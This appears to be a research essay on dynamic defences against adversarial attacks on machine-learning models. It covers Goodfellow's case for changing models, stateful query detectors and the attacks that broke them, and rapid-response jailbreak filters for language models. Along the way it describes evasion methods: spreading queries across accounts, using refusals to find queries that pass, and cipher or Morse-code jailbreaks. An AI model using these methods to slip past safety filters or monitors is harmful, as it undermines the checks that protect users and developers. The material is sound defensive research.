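A third possibility is to leave some mistakes in the model but stop attackers from using any of them for long, as Goodfellow recommended in 2019. Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, and Goodfellow argued that any frozen model would remain a "sitting duck". A dynamic defence keeps changing after release, for instance in response to the inputs it receives.

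### Goodfellow's argument

He asked how different kinds of model would do against an endless repeated-mistake attack. A fixed model without randomness repeats its first mistake for ever, so its error rate approaches 100%.

Now suppose that the model picks its answer at random, with probabilities that depend only on the input. The attacker can't rely on the first mistake he sees, because it may not happen again. He has to try several inputs repeatedly, estimate how often the model gets each one wrong, and decide when to stop searching. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the chance that the model gives the right answer $y$ to input $x$, his long-run success rate on that input is

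$$r_x=1-p(y\mid x).$$

If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the probability of the right answer, $p(y\mid x)$, must be below one half, so the error probability $r_x$ is above one half. A model that calls a certain picture of a bicycle a bird 60% of the time will keep making that mistake at the same rate, however many times the attacker sends the picture.

Goodfellow's conclusion that randomness can't bring the error rate below 50% unless the model makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs is slightly too strong. A model could favour the right answer on every input and still err occasionally. Such a model doesn't need its randomness, though, because its operator could remove nearly all the errors by running it many times on each input and taking the most common answer. The error rate can also fall below 50% if the model may abstain. If a model shown a bicycle answers "bird" 20%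 of the time, "bicycle" 10% and abstains otherwise, the attacker succeeds only 20% of the time, though he can repeat the attack indefinitely.

Finally, suppose the model stores every input and abstains whenever one is repeated. An attacker who repeats an input that caused a mistake now gets an abstention, and one who sends new inputs succeeds only at the ordinary error rate. With a 2% error rate and 10,000 turns, an attacker can cause about 200 mistakes, compared with about 9,950 against a fixed model.

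A model that can't abstain could instead give repeated inputs a random label. With ten classes, that label is wrong 90% of the time, so this does little against an attacker who wants any mistake. But an attacker who needs one particular wrong label gets it only 10% of the time.

### What a memory can't do

Goodfellow offered the memory as a first exercise, to show that a changing model can beat every fixed one at something. He did not think it was fit for real use, and gave three reasons:

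- *Near-copies.* The attacker can add a little noise to each copy. The defender can then reject approximate matches, the attacker can make larger changes, and so on. Goodfellow did not predict who would win.
- *Honest repeats.* If two people receive the same email and both ask a server whether it is spam, the second query is a repeat. A filter that treated every repeat as spam would hide a newsletter from everyone but its first reader.
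- *Mistakes collected in advance.* A white-box attacker can search his own copy of the model. At an error rate of 2% he needs about 500,000 inputs to collect 10,000 different mistakes, and he can then succeed on all 10,000 turns.

Developers also have a good reason to freeze their models. As Goodfellow admits, training updates often ruin a model, and nobody can yet verify in advance that an update procedure will keep producing reliable ones. Attackers may make this worse by sending inputs that teach the model the wrong thing. They can exploit even a model that only remembers past inputs, because submitting another person's picture first can make the model refuse it when the owner submits it.

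### Letting the attacker's knowledge go out of date

Goodfellow hoped that a better dynamic defence could survive what he called a "white fading to black box" attack, in which the attacker has a full description of the model at one moment, but the model then changes so unpredictably that the description soon becomes useless.

How soon an attacker's collected mistakes stop working depends on what share of them each update removes. If an attacker has collected 10,000 mistakes and each update leaves 90% of the remaining ones working, about 52 still work after 50 updates. If each update leaves 99.9% working, about 9,500 still work.

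The updates also have to depend on something the attacker lacks, such as secret random numbers or other people's queries. Otherwise, he could apply them to his own copy. Even then, changing the weights may not change the mistakes. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow showed results for five standard image classifiers. When attackers altered images to fool four of them, the fifth, which the attack had not used, got at most 6% of the images right. A service that switched among these five models would change all its weights at every switch and still fail on nearly all of those images.

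Goodfellow was fairly confident that a successful defence would have to be dynamic, but doubted that this would be enough. He suggested three additions:

- *Abstention for more reasons than repetition.* The boundary between the classes can't move far without spoiling the model's ordinary accuracy, so the model could abstain on inputs close to it.
- *Requests for labels.* A memory can tell that an input has come back but not what it shows. The model could ask a person for the true label of anything suspicious.
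- *Query limits.* Many honest users need only a few queries, so a limit could keep attackers from finding mistakes faster than updates remove them.

He suspected that these parts would work only together, with performance near zero if any was missing. If so, a researcher who tests one part alone may see no benefit even if the whole approach is sound, which also makes the proposal hard to refute.

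### Detecting the search for a mistake

Other researchers soon built memories that detect approximate matches, so that a service could spot a black-box attacker submitting many similar images before the attacker found a small change that worked.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence that keeps a history of each account's queries. A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, giving similar numbers to pictures that look alike. The defence compares each new query with the 50 most similar earlier ones and bans the account if the average distance is below a threshold. The threshold was set so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

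Since a banned attacker can open another account, the defence was measured by the number of accounts an attack used up. The Boundary attack always succeeded eventually but needed 288 accounts on average. The best adaptive attack tested, which disguised each query with a second neural network trained for the purpose, succeeded 76% of the time and needed about 97 accounts for each success. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, an attacker would have to spread this attack over more than a year to avoid all bans.

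These figures apply only to an attacker who wants to make a small change to a particular picture. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who would accept *any* misclassified picture would find one after about 13 random tries, which would look like ordinary use. The detector also needs about 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything, so he could then send that picture about 50 times from each account. If he has the model's weights, he can run the whole search on his own computer.

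*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) keeps one query history for all users to try to make extra accounts useless. The system rounds the pixel values coarsely and puts many short, overlapping stretches of them through a one-way hash function, which turns data into a number that nobody can feasibly turn back. It keeps 50 of these numbers as the picture's fingerprint, and two pictures match if their fingerprints share more than half of their numbers. The hash uses a secret value so that attackers can't compute fingerprints themselves, and this value changes whenever the operator clears the history, for instance once a day. The service refuses to answer a query that matches an earlier one, but it bans nobody, so an honest user who triggers a false alarm loses only one answer.

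The tests covered five attacks on four image tasks. The system usually detected an attack within seven queries, though the Boundary attack took up to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the earlier, account-based detector, attackers who continued after being detected succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Li and colleagues measured a false alarm rate below 0.1%, but they used standard test collections, which contain few repeats. Goodfellow had warned that a memory would look harmless on such collections for this reason. In a real service, thousands of people may send the same popular picture.

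Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) also broke the defence against small changes. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, they beat four detectors of this kind, including both of those above. They used the detectors' refusals to work out which queries would get through, and their best attacks succeeded almost every time on several datasets. Various changes to the detectors did not help much. Chen and colleagues had suggested delaying each ban so that an attacker couldn't tell which query had caused it. That would reveal less than an immediate refusal, but it would also let the attacker keep making queries until the ban takes effect.

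A detector that matches queries more loosely will catch more attacks but also refuse more honest queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on how well a broad class of detectors can manage this trade-off. Work on better detectors has continued, for example in *AdvQDet* (2024). But looser matching would not catch someone who photographs one bicycle after another until the model makes a mistake, because none of the photos is close to a copy of another.

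### Adapting to each input separately

Some defences do extra work on every input, either "purifying" the picture before classifying it or adjusting the model to suit it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of these defences with full access to them. None was significantly better than the best fixed defences, and four weakened the underlying model. The five below were all tested on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel.

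| What the defence does | Claimed accuracy under attack | Measured accuracy | Same model without the defence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that settles towards a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Removes whatever a second network finds suspicious | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Makes the model more confident in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
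| Cleans the picture with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| Cleans the picture until altered copies get similar answers | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |

The third defence could never have worked, because it nudges the picture towards the label the model already prefers. This leaves the label unchanged and only confuses attacks that rely on confidence scores. The fourth defence helped an undefended model a good deal, but a fixed model with adversarial training does better and runs far faster.

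These results provide little evidence about Goodfellow's proposal, because most of the nine defences retain nothing from an input after answering it. Apart from any randomness, an input that fools one of these defences once will fool it every time, so they are fixed models in his sense. But the results do show that extra components can make a defence look much stronger than it is. According to Croce and colleagues, the public leaderboard RobustBench excludes models that optimise during use because its standard attacks may not evaluate them accurately.

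### Updating a filter after the first successes

In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow said that the defender usually wins if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can train on the attack. Most defenders have to move first and then leave the defence unchanged, but a developer who updates a defence while it is in use can respond whenever an attack is discovered.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six kinds of jailbreak. Their best method worked as follows:

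1. Collect one or more successful examples of each kind.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 variations on each kind, aimed at a range of harmful requests.
3. Train the filter that screens users' prompts on the examples, the variations and some harmless prompts.

They then tried new jailbreaks of the same six kinds and of modified kinds. For example, a filter given harmful requests in a simple letter-shifting cipher was later tested on requests in Morse code. After one example of each kind, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the same kinds and by 93.6% for the modified ones, averaged over three models. Across both sorts of attack, the average success rate was about 1.3% with the variations and 12% without them. Another method, which blocked prompts that matched certain text patterns, also did well against the same kinds of jailbreak but much worse against the modified ones.

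The filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. This result looks slightly better than it should, because the filter was trained on harmless prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

A more serious weakness is that the modified jailbreaks were a fixed attack that nobody designed against the updated filter. Peng and colleagues accept that attackers who know about the method may get round it. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to stop it. AI companies' public bounties could supply some of the early examples.

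In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, no email got past the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is only weak evidence that blocking known attacks works against live attackers, because the organisers had improved the detectors at the same time.

Peng and colleagues also say that a rapid response is not enough when a single answer can cause great harm, because the update comes too late. The method suits cases in which an attacker has to use the model for a long time to do much damage, or in which people tend to try a jailbreak on something minor first.

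### Would the bird-or-bicycle winner have needed this?

Goodfellow, who helped design the bird-or-bicycle contest, wrote that its winner would "most likely need" a defence against correlated inputs, meaning inputs that depend on earlier ones. The contest's rules don't support this prediction.

The first confident mistake would have eliminated a defence, even if the defence would have refused to repeat it. Attackers could also have used their own copies of the model to search for an adversarial picture and then submitted only that picture, so there would have been no earlier similar queries for the defence to detect.

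Randomness would have made matters worse for the defender. Suppose a picture fools a randomised model once in 200 tries. A team that submitted 10 slightly different copies a day for 90 days would have a 99% chance of at least one success, if the tries were independent. Unpredictable updates might have helped by correcting a mistake after an attacker found it but before the organisers tested it. But this would have worked only if the current weights were secret, which the contest did not allow.

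So a winner would have needed a model in which no one could find a mistake, whether or not the model changed while in use. Goodfellow's argument applies much better to a service that answers millions of queries and can tolerate a few errors.

The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018 came closer to those conditions, since its attackers couldn't see the models' weights and had to search by sending queries. But its rules banned models from using memory. According to AIcrowd, they also gave each model only 40 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time. Even if an ordinary classifier took one millisecond per image, the slowest defence that Croce and colleagues tested would have needed more than half a second.

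### Rules that would give a changing model a fair test

To measure what a dynamic defence can do, organisers would have to run it as a live service for weeks and add up the harm. Goodfellow's lecture recommends defining such a test as a game, with possible moves and costs for each side. The defender's cost could be

$$H=\sum_{t\in A}h_t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{mistake on input }t]+\sum_{t\in U}\Big(a\,\mathbb{1}[\text{refusal of input }t]+b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{mistake on input }t]\Big).$$

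Here $A$ is the set of attackers' inputs and $U$ is the set of honest users' inputs. The number $h_t$ is the harm from an attack that succeeds at time $t$, $a$ is the penalty for refusing an honest user, and $b$ is the penalty for giving one a wrong answer.

Here is an invented example. A model with an ordinary error rate of 2% receives 10,000 attack inputs and 100,000 honest ones, 3% of which repeat earlier inputs. Each successful attack costs 1 and each refusal 0.1. (Wrong answers to honest users are about equally common in every row, so the table leaves them out.)

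| Defence | Successful attacks | Honest users refused | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 9,951 | 0 | 9,951 |
| Memory of exact copies, black-box attackers | 200 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Memory of exact copies, white-box attackers | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,300 |

The memory reduces the harm by 95% until attackers start altering their copies or obtain the weights. Even in the middle row, the fixed model would be better if refusing an honest user did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a successful attack.

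The honest traffic has to be realistic, with popular pictures that many people send, bursts of nearly identical photographs, and users who try again after a refusal. Otherwise a memory appears to have no drawbacks. Realistic traffic would also let the score reflect attacks that make the defence refuse honest people.

Organisers could give attackers the full model on the first day and only its outputs after that, which is the case Goodfellow hopes for. They should also run a frozen copy of each defence alongside the changing one, without telling attackers which is which. If attacks on the changing copy become less successful over the weeks and attacks on the frozen copy don't, the attackers' knowledge is going out of date.

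Each team would need a query limit shared among all its accounts. A daily limit, with unused queries expiring at midnight, would be better than one large total, which a team could save for the last hour, when the defence no longer has time to learn. The organisers would also have to supply true labels after a fixed delay that imitates the time an operator needs to notice an attack.

That delay can matter as much as the quality of the update. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time and an update reduces this to 2%, a fifteenfold cut like the one for modified jailbreaks. Over 10,000 tries, the attack would succeed about 3,000 times without an update, 230 times if the update came after 100 tries, and 1,600 times if it came after 5,000.

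The hardest choice is how to set $h_t$. For spam, counting every success equally is reasonable, since each message that gets through reaches another person. For instructions on making a weapon, the first success does nearly all the harm. Total harm then depends almost entirely on whether anyone succeeds, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest, and a defence that learns only from successful attacks can't start learning until nearly all the harm is done.
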